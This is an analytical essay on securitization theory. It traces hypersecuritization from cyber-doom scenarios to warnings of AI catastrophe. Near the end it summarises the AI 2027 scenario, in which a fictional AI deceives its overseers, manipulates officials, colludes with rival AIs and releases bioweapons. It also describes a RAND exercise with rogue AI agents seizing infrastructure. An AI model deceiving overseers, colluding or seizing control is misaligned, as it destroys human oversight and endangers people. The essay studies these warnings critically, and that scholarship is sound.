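# Hypersecuritization, Everyday Security Practices and Technification, from Cyber Security to AI Catastrophe

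## What is securitization, and why was it applied to computers?

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, so that an audience accepts urgent measures outside normal politics. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, of whom Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver are the best known. They wanted to explain why some problems come to count as security matters while others, sometimes deadlier, are left to ordinary ministries and courts. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum extended the theory to computers in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They argued that cyber threats are presented as security issues in three characteristic ways, which they named hypersecuritization, everyday security practices and technification. Other scholars have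 since applied the theory to artificial intelligence, where some warnings concern the survival of humanity.

### Security as a speech act

In the 1980s, many researchers wanted to extend the study of security beyond armies and borders to the environment, poverty or human rights. Wæver objected in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that this expansion had no clear limit. If anything that can hurt anyone is a security problem, then "security problem" means little more than "bad thing". But people still associate security with defense, so the state tends to become responsible for fending off any problem given that label. He proposed keeping the concept's old core, the survival of a political community, and studying what people do when they invoke security.

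Ole Wæver argues that calling something a security problem is a speech act, meaning that saying the words performs an action, as in betting, promising or naming a ship. A state official who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

Wæver uses the theory of war to explain why anyone would grant such a right. A state that loses a war may lose the power to decide anything else, so the war takes precedence over schools, roads and budgets. An economic or political threat takes the same precedence if it could undo the political order and thereby "alter the premises for all other questions".

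Rulers can easily abuse this. In Eastern Europe during the Cold War, Wæver's main case, governments could suppress almost any contact with Western society by treating it as a danger to the system. Western politicians who favored détente tried to give them fewer excuses to do so. From this, Wæver drew a general preference for "less security, more politics!" Moving an issue out of the logic of threat and emergency and back into open political debate is called desecuritization. He also stressed that the speech act can fail. In his reading, the regimes fell in 1989 partly because nobody in the elite would make the old call to order.

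Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a full scheme in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A securitizing actor, usually someone in authority, declares that a referent object (the thing that needs protection) faces an existential threat (a threat to its survival). The actor asks for extraordinary measures that ordinary rules would not permit, and an audience accepts or refuses. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that until the audience accepts, the actor has made only a "securitizing move".

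For example, on 11 March 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced at a live televised press conference that the country would lock down for two weeks against the coronavirus. She was the securitizing actor, the pandemic was the threat, and the lockdown was the extraordinary measure. The referent objects were Denmark's citizens, its health system and its welfare state, and the audience was the nation watching. *Translations of Security* (Berling, Gad and colleagues, 2022) opens with this scene and grants that some would call it a classic securitization. It finds the case more complicated, because government agencies, companies and citizens still had to translate the message into their daily practice.

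Scholars also disagree about what counts as successful securitization. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), reports that some require only that the actor gain support for security measures, while others require that a government carry them out. The size of a danger does not determine whether securitization succeeds. Critical Legal Thinking observes that road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism does, but governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

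*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) placed public issues on a scale from nonpoliticized to politicized to securitized. An issue is nonpoliticized when "the state does not deal with it" and nobody debates it publicly. It is politicized when it is part of public policy and requires government decisions and money. Once it is securitized, officials handle it quickly, without the usual debate, and in ways that may break legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought the nonpoliticized category was empty, since the state regulates nearly every public issue. They therefore redefined nonpoliticized issues as those that attract little political or media attention and that people settle by consensus and technical measures. They defined politicized issues as those that politicians and journalists watch closely and argue over, usually with several policies under consideration.

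The revision allowed securitization theory to cover computer security, which engineers had long handled in this quiet, technical way. It also means that an issue can leave political debate in two ways, by being treated as an emergency or by becoming a matter of technical management.

### Why the Copenhagen School first left computers out

The 1998 book divided security into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. A later article by Wæver and Carsten Bagge Laustsen added religion. Each sector has typical threats and referent objects. In the military sector the referent object is still the state, as LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* notes, whereas in the societal sector it is a collective identity and in the environmental sector an ecosystem or an endangered species. Each sector also has its own grammar, a typical way of connecting threats, referent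 objects and securitizing actors. War, for instance, sets one will against another, while environmental damage is mostly unintended, which Wæver saw as one reason the language of security fits it awkwardly. Sectors are categories that analysts use to study security, so whether cyber security deserves its own depends on whether people speak about it in a distinctive and consequential way.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's book mentions the Pentagon's attempt to securitize hacking as a catastrophic danger to critical infrastructure, but sets it aside because it had "no cascading effects on other security issues". One such warning came in May 1996, when the General Accounting Office, which investigates the US government for Congress, published a report on attacks against Defense Department computers. AP reported that the document included Pentagon estimates of up to 250,000 attempts a year to penetrate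 military networks, of which 65 percent succeeded. The military detected and reported about one in 150. The investigators called the attacks a multimillion-dollar nuisance at the least and a serious threat to national security at worst. In follow-up testimony, GAO (1996) described hackers as unauthorized people who break into systems to browse, steal or alter data, deny service to others, or cause other harm.

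The 1998 objection seems to concern political consequences more than damage. An alarm about hackers might change how a defense ministry runs its machines and still leave untouched how governments deal with armies, trade or national identity. (The word "cascading" has a second career in this literature. In hypersecuritization it describes the harms inside a disaster scenario, which is a different thing from the spread of one security issue into others.)

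Hansen and Nissenbaum replied that much had changed. They pointed to institutions as proof that the securitization had succeeded: President Clinton's commission on critical infrastructure protection in 1996, the prominence of cyber security in the Department of Homeland Security, President Bush's *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in 2003 and a NATO-backed cyber defense center in Estonia in 2008. They also denied that the issue was separate from other sectors. Armed forces had come to depend on digital technology. China, Singapore and Myanmar restricted internet access in the name of national culture and the safety of the regime. Disputes over data had come to involve commercial interests, privacy and government surveillance all at once.

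The reply about institutions is the weaker of the two. Clinton's commission predates the book that events had supposedly made out of date, and it is fairly normal for governments to set up commissions and publish strategy papers. If securitization requires an audience to tolerate broken rules, the reply should include an example of a broken rule. The 2003 strategy, which Hansen and Nissenbaum quote, in fact stated that federal authorities should not intrude into homes and small businesses to make networks secure. The list of institutions does show that cyber security had become a high and lasting priority. The reply about other sectors is stronger because it answers the 1998 objection by the objection's own standard. By 2009, claims about networks were regularly also claims about armies, regimes or markets.

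Security scholars had written about "cyber war", "netwar" and "critical infrastructure protection", but had hardly asked what follows from joining "cyber" to "security". Hansen and Nissenbaum wanted to identify the threats and referent objects typical of cyber security as a new sector, show how to analyze particular cases, and show what is politically at stake when people treat computer problems as security problems rather than as economic, criminal or purely technical ones. They also hoped to draw computer scientists into the discussion, since design decisions affect the balance between security, access, trust and privacy.

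### Computer security plus securitization

Their account of the sector begins with engineers. One of the earliest uses of "cyber security" they found is in *Computers at Risk*, a 1991 report by an American advisory body, the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board. The report defined security as protecting data against unwanted disclosure, modification or destruction, and safeguarding the systems themselves. Most computer scientists thought in these terms. They wanted programs with few serious bugs and systems that were hard for outsiders to enter. They also knew that complex systems are unpredictable and can fail without an attacker. Little of this counts as security by the Copenhagen School's standards, because nobody's survival is at issue and nobody asks for emergency powers.

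The same report, however, also contains very different prose. It stated that "We are at risk" and that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. It conceded that no major attack had occurred, but said there was reason to think that "our luck will soon run out". It also complained that few people outside the profession had experienced a computer security incident, so the public could hardly grasp the problem. Eleven years later the board repeated this complaint in a report subtitled *Pay Now or Pay Later*. Hansen and Nissenbaum recognize two common claims of securitizing speech here, that disaster will come soon unless someone acts and that the audience is too complacent to see it. They conclude that cyber security is computer security plus securitization, which joins the engineers' technical vocabulary to the vocabulary of national security.

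### How a network comes to matter politically

The Copenhagen School had always held that securitization works best for bounded groups such as states and nations, and it excluded problems that concern only individuals. Yet people who speak of cyber security constantly mention networks and individuals. Hansen and Nissenbaum explain this through linked referent objects. A broken network or a stolen password is not in itself a political emergency, so a speaker who wants a threat to a network to count politically connects it to the economy, society or government that depends on the network. The economy, in turn, is readily connected to the state.

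A threat to an individual needs a similar link to something collective before it becomes a security issue. In the case of privacy, a citizen whose emails the government reads has suffered a private wrong. To make it a security issue, her defenders may argue that surveillance upsets the proper balance between the individual and the state, or that it violates values at the core of the community's identity. These arguments rest on an old idea in political theory that individuals give authority to the state in exchange for protection. A claim about national security therefore always contains some idea of the individual's safety, and vice versa.

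Hansen and Nissenbaum accept that several discourses compete, but deny that each has its own referent object. They disagree here with Ronald Deibert, a political scientist who had divided the field into four discourses, about the nation, the state, private persons and the network. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials defended data-mining in the name of the War on Terror, and civil liberties groups fought it in the name of privacy. Deibert's scheme would treat these as separate discourses, whereas Hansen and Nissenbaum see rival versions of one relationship, between citizen and liberal state. Their view fits the dispute better, since each side was making claims about what the other wanted to protect. Linking referent objects also serves interests, as when companies describe intrusions as a national problem and so strengthen their own calls for prosecuting cyber crime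 and protecting intellectual property.

### The three concepts and the AI catastrophe claim

Hansen and Nissenbaum use three concepts to describe the grammar of the cyber sector. Hypersecuritization is securitization through scenarios that have not yet happened, in which many severe harms follow one another almost instantly. Everyday security practices are appeals to ordinary people's experience that win their cooperation and make disaster scenarios more believable. Technification presents an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, in service of a politically neutral goal. Hansen and Nissenbaum say that the three are especially striking in the cyber sector and that their interplay gives the sector its character, but not that they occur only there. This leaves open whether they turn up together elsewhere.

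For AI, the comparison uses the AI catastrophe claim, which is any claim that advanced AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control, whether by accident, misuse or its own action. Bareis and Ackerl find that debates on existential risk center on a power-seeking intelligence that takes over critical infrastructure or humanity as a whole. The definition used here also covers people who use AI to kill on a large scale. It includes both kinds of catastrophe that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes: decisive ones, which are sudden and which most writing on the subject describes, and accumulative ones, which build up gradually. A warning about biased hiring software, lost jobs or an emptied bank account counts only if the speaker presents it as a step toward mass death or lost control.

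An AI catastrophe claim becomes a securitizing move only when the speaker asks an audience to accept measures outside normal politics. A researcher who just publishes an estimate of the chance of human extinction has not attempted securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organizations and the press. Some of the official documents named adversaries and called for urgent action, but others, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, mainly described risks to manage through regulation. Across all 25 texts, the researchers applied the code "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. The sample is too small to establish which approach prevails in American politics, but it shows that talk of AI dangers often includes no demand for emergency powers.

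The technical organizations mostly portrayed AI as a threat to all of humanity. Securitization on behalf of a group larger than the state, such as humanity, is called macrosecuritization. Buzan and Wæver (2009) proposed the concept in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, and Vuori counts the campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change among its main cases.

A speaker who names humanity as the referent object does not need to explain why anyone should care about a network, but she may have trouble finding an audience. The Copenhagen School had long assumed that claims on behalf of the whole world, like claims on behalf of single individuals, face this difficulty because people organize and make decisions in states and similar groups. Warnings about AI therefore often reach governments as warnings about national security too. The two kinds of warning can require different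 remedies, since, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe, competition between states can undermine the international coordination needed to address a danger to everyone.

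## What is hypersecuritization?

Hansen and Nissenbaum took the word hypersecuritization from Barry Buzan, who defined it in 2004 as "a tendency both to exaggerate threats and to resort to excessive countermeasures". To apply this definition, an analyst must already know how big the threat is and how strong a response it deserves.

Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition for two reasons. Calling some threats exaggerated implies that others are real and correctly described. They study security as a speech act, and that approach does not let the analyst sort threats this way. They also thought "exaggerated" mostly describes whether a warning succeeded, since people call a warning exaggerated when it has failed to convince them. They wanted to describe a warning's content, which can be the same whether or not the warning succeeds.

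Their point about success is only partly right, because an audience can accept a warning and later conclude that the speaker overstated it. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments convinced their legislatures that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and the claim is now a standard example of exaggeration.

Buzan's excessive countermeasures also disappear from the new definition, though Hansen and Nissenbaum do not discuss the loss. Consistency probably required it, because nobody can call a measure excessive without some view of the danger. But it changes what the concept covers. Buzan's term described what governments say and do, while the revised one describes a kind of disaster scenario, which may lead to emergency powers or to nothing more than a research budget. (The prefix "hyper" still suggests excess to most readers, whatever the definition.)

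### The features, in one scenario

In the scenarios, harms build up in a near-instant cascade that has no precedent, and the damage spreads from computer networks to everything else that people want to protect. All securitization involves some speculation about the future, so Hansen and Nissenbaum distinguish hypersecuritization by its speed and interlocking effects.

One of their examples comes from RAND, the think tank that had worked on American nuclear strategy. On 23 March 1996 about 60 people from government, universities and industry met at its Washington offices for an exercise called "The Day After… in Cyberspace II". According to RAND's *An Exploration of Cyberspace Security R&D Investment Strategies for DARPA* (1996), the purpose was to gather ideas for research that would make the country's information infrastructure more secure. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds advanced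 research, was the sponsor. The scenario included these incidents, in Hansen and Nissenbaum's summary:

- unspecified Russians loot European and American banks electronically;
- computer viruses cause financial havoc and make planes and trains crash;
- the power fails at airbases;
- cash machines and news broadcasts malfunction;
- somebody manipulates the stock market.

The length of the list matters because most of these incidents, taken alone, are clearly someone's job to handle. The police investigate a bank theft, and engineers restore power to an airbase. When everything fails together, no single agency is responsible for the response, and the listener starts to think about the survival of the country.

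The cascade is harder to find, because the incidents are connected mainly by happening at the same time. Emptying bank accounts does not crash a train, and a false news broadcast does not cut off an airbase's electricity. Hansen and Nissenbaum concede that attacks on different systems need not be directly connected, and they attribute the cascading effects to the attacks being large and simultaneous.

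"Cascade" therefore covers two claims. One is that one failure physically causes the next, as when a power cut stops the cash machines. The other is that an enemy could attack many systems in one campaign and overwhelm a society that could have handled each attack separately. Engineers can examine the physical claim by tracing which systems depend on which. The claim about a campaign also depends on whether some enemy has the skill, money and motive, which engineers can't determine by tracing those dependencies.

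The list alone also conveys little about speed, which is clearer in *Cyber War*, a 2010 book by Robert Knake and Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cyber security. The book opens with an attack that cripples American infrastructure and kills thousands of people within minutes. If a disaster will be over before a parliament can meet, all the important decisions have to be made beforehand, when the public has seen nothing go wrong.

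RAND's scenario illustrates the spread to other referent objects. A broken cash machine hurts an individual customer, looting hurts a bank, a manipulated stock market hurts the economy, and a blackout at an airbase hurts the armed forces. Hansen and Nissenbaum stress how easily the scenario crosses the lines between the individual and the collective, the public and the private, and the economic and the military, which security scholars usually consider crucial.

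Lastly, the scenario had no founding incident, meaning a past disaster that shows an audience what the threatened one would be like. The events on the list had never all happened at once, though some had small precedents. In 1994, for example, a Russian programmer, Vladimir Levin, moved about $10 million out of Citibank customers' accounts.

RAND's exercise had the form of hypersecuritization without much of the politics. Its organizers wanted research proposals, and participants suggested some, such as a recorder for network traffic modelled on an aircraft's black box. Because American law barred the National Security Agency from collecting information about citizens, participants also wondered whether software could strip personal details from network traffic so that the agency could help track attackers. They were looking for a way to stay within the law rather than asking an audience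 to accept that rules be broken.

### Borrowed disasters and war games

Speakers who lack a founding incident can borrow one by analogy. Winn Schwartau, a computer security expert and novelist, warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and in 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The analogy gives a hypothetical attack a date, a death toll and pictures of burning ships. It also brings in assumptions about the enemy and the proper response, because at Pearl Harbor a foreign state's armed forces surprised an unprepared country, which then went to war. A criminal gang or a software fault could cause a blackout as damaging as one caused by a foreign military, but there would be no country to go to war with.

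Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, uses the term "cyber-doom" for hypothetical cyberattacks on infrastructure that have catastrophic physical, social and economic effects. The Mercatus Center, which published some of his work, attributes the popularity of these scenarios to frustration at how little attention the public and policymakers paid to cyber threats, and to a belief that fear can persuade better than rational discussion of strategy.

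War games presented such scenarios in a more respectable setting. RAND had developed its "The Day After" format for studies of nuclear proliferation, and has since run exercises about AI crises as well. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a different cyber scenario that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995, before the 1996 exercise. The players were senior national security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies. *US Worries About Growing Threat Of 'Cyberwar' in Information Age*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts a version in which Iranian forces advance on Saudi Arabia in the year 2000. As the United States and its allies prepare to respond, hidden programs knock out telephone and power networks, viruses disrupt the banks, planes and trains crash, and the American military is paralyzed. Here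 the many harms do have a common purpose, to keep American troops at home.

Across the six runs, Molander and colleagues looked for a consensus on how grave the threat was and found none. But participants almost always became more worried as the exercise went on, and the researchers reported that they did too. They took this as a sign of how many hard problems the subject contained. It could equally be an effect of the method, since people who spend hours in a vivid scenario may come to think it more likely. RAND had no comparison group that studied the same vulnerabilities without the Iranian invasion, so we can't tell whether participants became more worried because of what they learned or because the scenario swayed them.

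Though afraid, the players did not demand drastic action. They broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defense, and nobody supported a government takeover of the media or the internet. They disagreed about whether to mix domestic policing with foreign intelligence. They most liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country running under attack. Some preferred to wait, reasoning that a network under constant attack would develop its own immunity. These ordinary policy disagreements suggest that Hansen and Nissenbaum were right to separate the disaster scenario from the countermeasures.

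Officials also used war games to persuade industry executives, who were the audience in securitization theory's terms. President Clinton's commission on critical infrastructure held its first game in Albuquerque in January 1997. Washington Technology (1997) reported that the games were meant to show the threats to the nation's networks and to build support for a defense plan among the executives, who feared more regulation.

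But a war game can also make a scenario look less convincing. In 2002, faculty from the US Naval War College and analysts from Gartner, a technology research company, held a three-day exercise named "Digital Pearl Harbor". Experts on telecommunications, the internet, electric power and finance played the attackers. According to The Register's *Mock cyberwar fails to end mock civilization* (2002), the outcome did not support the predictions of mass devastation. The article mocks the officials who made those predictions, so it is not neutral. Still, the exercise was a harder test of the scenario than asking officials to imagine that the attacks had already succeeded, because the experts had to work out how to carry them out.

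### Nuclear war, environmental decline and pandemics

Hansen and Nissenbaum compare cyber disaster with other large dangers to show what is unusual about it. Nuclear deterrence also depended on imagining something that had never happened, a nuclear exchange between great powers. But people could learn from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what one bomb had done to one city, and then think about thousands of bombs. A cyberattack has no comparable unit, and nobody can multiply the effects of one stolen password into the collapse of a country.

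Reid's doctoral dissertation on fear and optimism about cyber conflict found that American spending on cyber operations had become comparable to spending on the nuclear triad, the country's land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Nuclear budgets had grown after the Second World War showed what the weapons could do, but no comparable event preceded the growth in cyber budgets. This is a problem for the view that securitization requires a founding incident. However, the spending may have less to do with doomsday scenarios than it seems, since states also pay for cyber operations to spy and to support ordinary military campaigns.

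Environmental and cyber warnings are similar in scale, because both concern an entire system on which everyone depends, but the threats develop at different speeds. Environmental damage usually builds up gradually until it reaches a threshold, after which events may accelerate. This leaves time for measurements, treaties and arguments, whereas a cyber cascade that takes minutes leaves almost none. Environmental campaigners also have better pictures, such as melting ice caps, dying forests and endangered animals. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought a digital network was hard to show in an image, especially when no disaster had occurred.

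Film-makers have since found a way around this difficulty by leaving out the network and showing the consequences of an attack, which audiences can understand without seeing a computer virus. In 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a documentary-style drama about a cyberattack that cuts off the country's electricity for ten days. Much of it looks like phone videos recorded by ordinary people as shops empty and riots break out.

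Hansen and Nissenbaum also say that both kinds of warning emphasize irreversibility, since an extinct species or a lost digital system can never be recreated in full. This describes the warnings reasonably well, but the comparison makes the cyber warnings seem more plausible than they are. Operators can restore data from backups and replace machines, though deaths during a long blackout would be irreversible. Gomez and Villar (2018), in *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread*, note that the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid caused only a temporary disruption. They add that Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities, affected nearly a third of the country's centrifuges in 2010 but did no more damage than normal wear and tear.

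In a single footnote in 2009, Hansen and Nissenbaum wrote that securitized pandemics share the instantaneity of cyber disasters but, outside the most gruesome science fiction, are easier to contain within part of the world. The coronavirus pandemic does not fit this well. About ten weeks passed between the first public reports in Wuhan and the Danish lockdown, which is fast for a government but slow compared with a computer network. The virus also reached nearly every country, while the worst cyberattacks so far have left most of the world's computers working.

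### Why a quiet record settles so little

Past events can hardly prove or disprove a warning about an unprecedented disaster. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this a crucial ambiguity. Critics can easily call the warning exaggerated because it relies so heavily on an imagined future and describes such great harm. But the greater the harm, the worse it would be to ignore a warning that turned out to be true. The lack of precedent can even help the person giving the warning, since nobody can show that the disaster is impossible.

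In 2015, for example, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that "Cyber Armageddon" scenarios did not reflect the real threats facing the country. The same year, President Obama asked an audience to imagine cyberattacks that plunged cities into darkness, and Senator Susan Collins supported a bill on sharing threat information, arguing that it would make a "cyber 9/11" less likely. All three could be right, because Clapper was describing what to expect, while Obama and Collins were describing what might happen.

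The absence of a catastrophic cyberattack so far is some evidence that the warnings are exaggerated. Lawson (2019), in *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States*, observes that warnings of cyber-doom had continued for more than two decades without any attack coming close to the predicted effects. Gomez and Villar cite research that found fewer than fifty cases of noticeable damage to critical infrastructure. In another study they cite, only five of 68 states with cyber programs had shown that they could do substantial damage. If devastating a country through a cyberattack were cheap and easy, someone would probably have done it by now. The record is much weaker evidence against an attack that is difficult and would make sense only in a major war, which is the kind RAND's 1995 scenario described.

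### Does the concept hold up?

Hansen and Nissenbaum tested their framework on one case, the 2007 attacks on Estonian websites, which did not amount to a cascade. Geelen (2016) thought this was too little evidence. His master's thesis, *Cyber Securitization and Security Policy*, applies the framework to about three decades of Dutch policy, using official statements, policy documents and political debates from the mid-1980s onward. It traces how the subject changed from a technical matter into part of infrastructure protection around 2000, when officials feared that old software would misread the new date, and then into cyber security. Geelen found that Dutch policy gradually came to overlap with the framework.

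This supports the claim that the framework describes more than American rhetoric, and suggests that hypersecuritization can develop slowly, through years of quiet administration. But the Dutch documents may overlap with an American-inspired framework only because Dutch officials read American documents. And in Geelen's account, the greatest urgency came after a real event. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites, including those of the Dutch government. The breach was not a national catastrophe, but ministers could cite it and did not have to rely on comparisons to Pearl Harbor.

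Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a security scholar, doubts that disaster scenarios are typical of the whole field. Her 2020 handbook chapter, *Cybersecurity Between Hypersecuritization and Technological Routine*, argues that cyber security politics lies on a continuum between securitization and technical routine, and that its position depends on the context and the issue. A defense secretary's speech about a cyber Pearl Harbor would be near one end, and an agency's monthly software updates near the other. Scholars who study only leaders' speeches miss the specialized officials, consultants and other experts who have often shaped the idea of the threat before any leader mentions it. Dunn Cavelty also points out that many current security problems in Western countries concern the disruption of daily life more than the survival of the state.

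Her argument limits what hypersecuritization can explain. The concept fits a certain kind of public warning, but we cannot infer from a few famous speeches that officials spend their days preparing for the end of civilization. Her case is conceptual, though, and she does not count how much of cyber policy falls at each end.

Gomez and Villar studied the audience, asking why people dread cyberattacks when so few have done serious damage. They ran two experiments with university students recruited online, one with 120 from outside computing and the other with 112 from computer science and related subjects. Each participant read about an imaginary country that relied heavily on computers. Depending on the version, a cyber operation that cut off power had hit a similar country, the participant's own country, both, or neither. Participants then rated how threatening cyberspace was on a ten-point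 scale, with five as neutral.

Among the students from outside computing, the average rating was 4.2 when neither country had suffered an attack, 5.7 when only the foreign country had, and 6.7 when both had. An attack at home alone did not raise the rating significantly. Gomez and Villar suggest that people without technical knowledge assume similar countries have similar systems, and therefore think that what happened abroad could easily happen at home. Among the computing students, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

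This is thin evidence that knowledge protects people from unwarranted dread, although the researchers read it as support for that idea. The estimated effects among computing students were a little over half as large as those among the other participants. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect larger effects, so the second experiment may have been too small to detect effects of this size. The "experts" were also students, and the researchers call the result for this group inconclusive.

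The experiments are also weaker evidence about hypersecuritization than they seem. Participants read that attackers had already hit a power plant, which is closer to a founding incident than to an imagined cascade across a whole society. One group became more afraid when the attack had happened in a country like their own. This fits Hansen and Nissenbaum's view that precedents make warnings stronger, but it does not show that a scenario without a precedent would have the same effect. Nobody asked participants whether they would accept emergency measures, and a person who dreads an attack can still object to surveillance.

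Renaud and Dupuis, in *Cyber security fear appeals*, reviewed research on messages that try to change behavior by frightening people, and found disagreement about whether they help or are advisable. Health researchers have long found that such messages work best when people also hear about something effective they can do themselves. Most cyber-doom scenarios offer little advice of this kind. In *American Blackout*, the family that copes best had already stocked a hideout with food, water and weapons.

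## Do warnings of AI catastrophe take the form of hypersecuritization?

Some warnings of AI catastrophe have every feature of hypersecuritization, including a near-instant cascade and a lack of precedent. The most famous warning does not, because it describes no scenario.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

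The sentence contains a threat, extinction, and by implication a referent object, humanity. It gives no cause, sequence of events or date, so a reader can't tell how quickly extinction would happen. This could count as macrosecuritization, which only needs a threat to a group larger than the state. The demand is also mild, since governments have many priorities and pay for most of their work on pandemics out of ordinary health budgets. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. Including a scenario would probably have reduced the number of signatures, because people who agree that AI could kill everyone often disagree about how it would happen.

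Like the Pearl Harbor analogy in cyber security, the comparison with nuclear war gives a familiar scale to something nobody has seen. The signatories asked only for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim because it compares the size of the risks. Bareis and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning to the European Parliament in September 2023.

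Researchers still warn of AI catastrophe without giving a scenario. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted him and then added scenarios in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or lose control of it. Such coverage may give readers a disaster scenario that the researcher did not describe.

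### *AI 2027* and its update

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) tells a disaster story in great detail. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, which has two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research in 2027 and builds systems far more capable than people.

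In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the company's newest system, Agent-5, deceives the committee that oversees it and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials in Washington. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, and both countries create special zones where AI directs the building of factories. In 2029 the rival AIs arrange a peace deal and a joint successor, which secretly serves their goals instead of either country's. By mid-2030 the successor finds that people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and most of humanity dies within hours.

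*AI 2027* has some of the features of hypersecuritization. Nothing like the events it describes has happened before, and they connect the military, the economy, the media and the government so closely that nobody can deal with any of them separately. The killing at the end is almost instant. But the story lacks the long list of severe harms. Before 2030 most diseases become curable, poverty ends and the stock market soars, and people trust the machines more with every week that passes without trouble. The story is frightening because so little in its world looks alarming, unlike the crashed trains and looted banks on RAND's 1996 list.

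The catastrophe is also slower than a cyber cascade, which takes minutes. In the race ending, people have about two and a half years between losing control and dying, although most of them don't know that anything is wrong. Agent-5, however, thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so six months is roughly a century for it. Ordinary politics still matters a great deal before people lose control. The other ending starts when public pressure and fear lead the oversight committee to vote 6–4 to slow down.

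The race ending also accounts for the strongest evidence against disaster warnings, the failure of earlier ones to come true. Its characters remember predictions of AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes that never happened, and dismiss the remaining critics as Luddites. A long period without AI disasters would therefore fit the story as well as it fits the view that AI is safe. This makes the last part of *AI 2027* very hard to disprove in advance, although its earlier parts contain dates and numbers that anyone can check.

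Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was accurate prediction. In securitization theory's terms, they described a threat but did not ask for emergency measures. Nineteen months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, did ask for such measures. It described pausing or slowing the most advanced AI development as "incredibly urgent", ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. It forecast that, unless someone deliberately slows development, AI good enough for a company to prefer it to all its human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI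 will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The update contains a demand but does not describe a cascading disaster. Most of it extrapolates trends, and an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is moving influenced it most. The group therefore published its disaster scenario and its demand in separate documents, and an analyst who reads only one will misjudge what the group is doing.

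### RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025, using the "Day After" method of its 1990s cyber exercises. The exercise belongs to a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials that advises the president.

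In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) launched the attack without human direction. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and no one knows why.

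This scenario fits hypersecuritization better than *AI 2027* does. Its harms are severe, numerous, nearly simultaneous and unprecedented, and they pass easily from computers to streets, water supplies and armies. Agents that spread from system to system cause all of these harms, which avoids a weakness of RAND's 1996 list, where little connected the incidents except their timing.

But RAND assumed this cause. Smith and colleagues admit that it is unclear how a loss of control might happen, but they focused on it because people often describe the potential harm as very large. Hansen and Nissenbaum had noticed the same reasoning in cyber security.

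The players struggled most to work out who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the culprit was an AI that nobody controlled, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. This is a good argument against using Pearl Harbor as a precedent for AI, since an official with that analogy in mind might mobilize against the country whose help the United States most needed.

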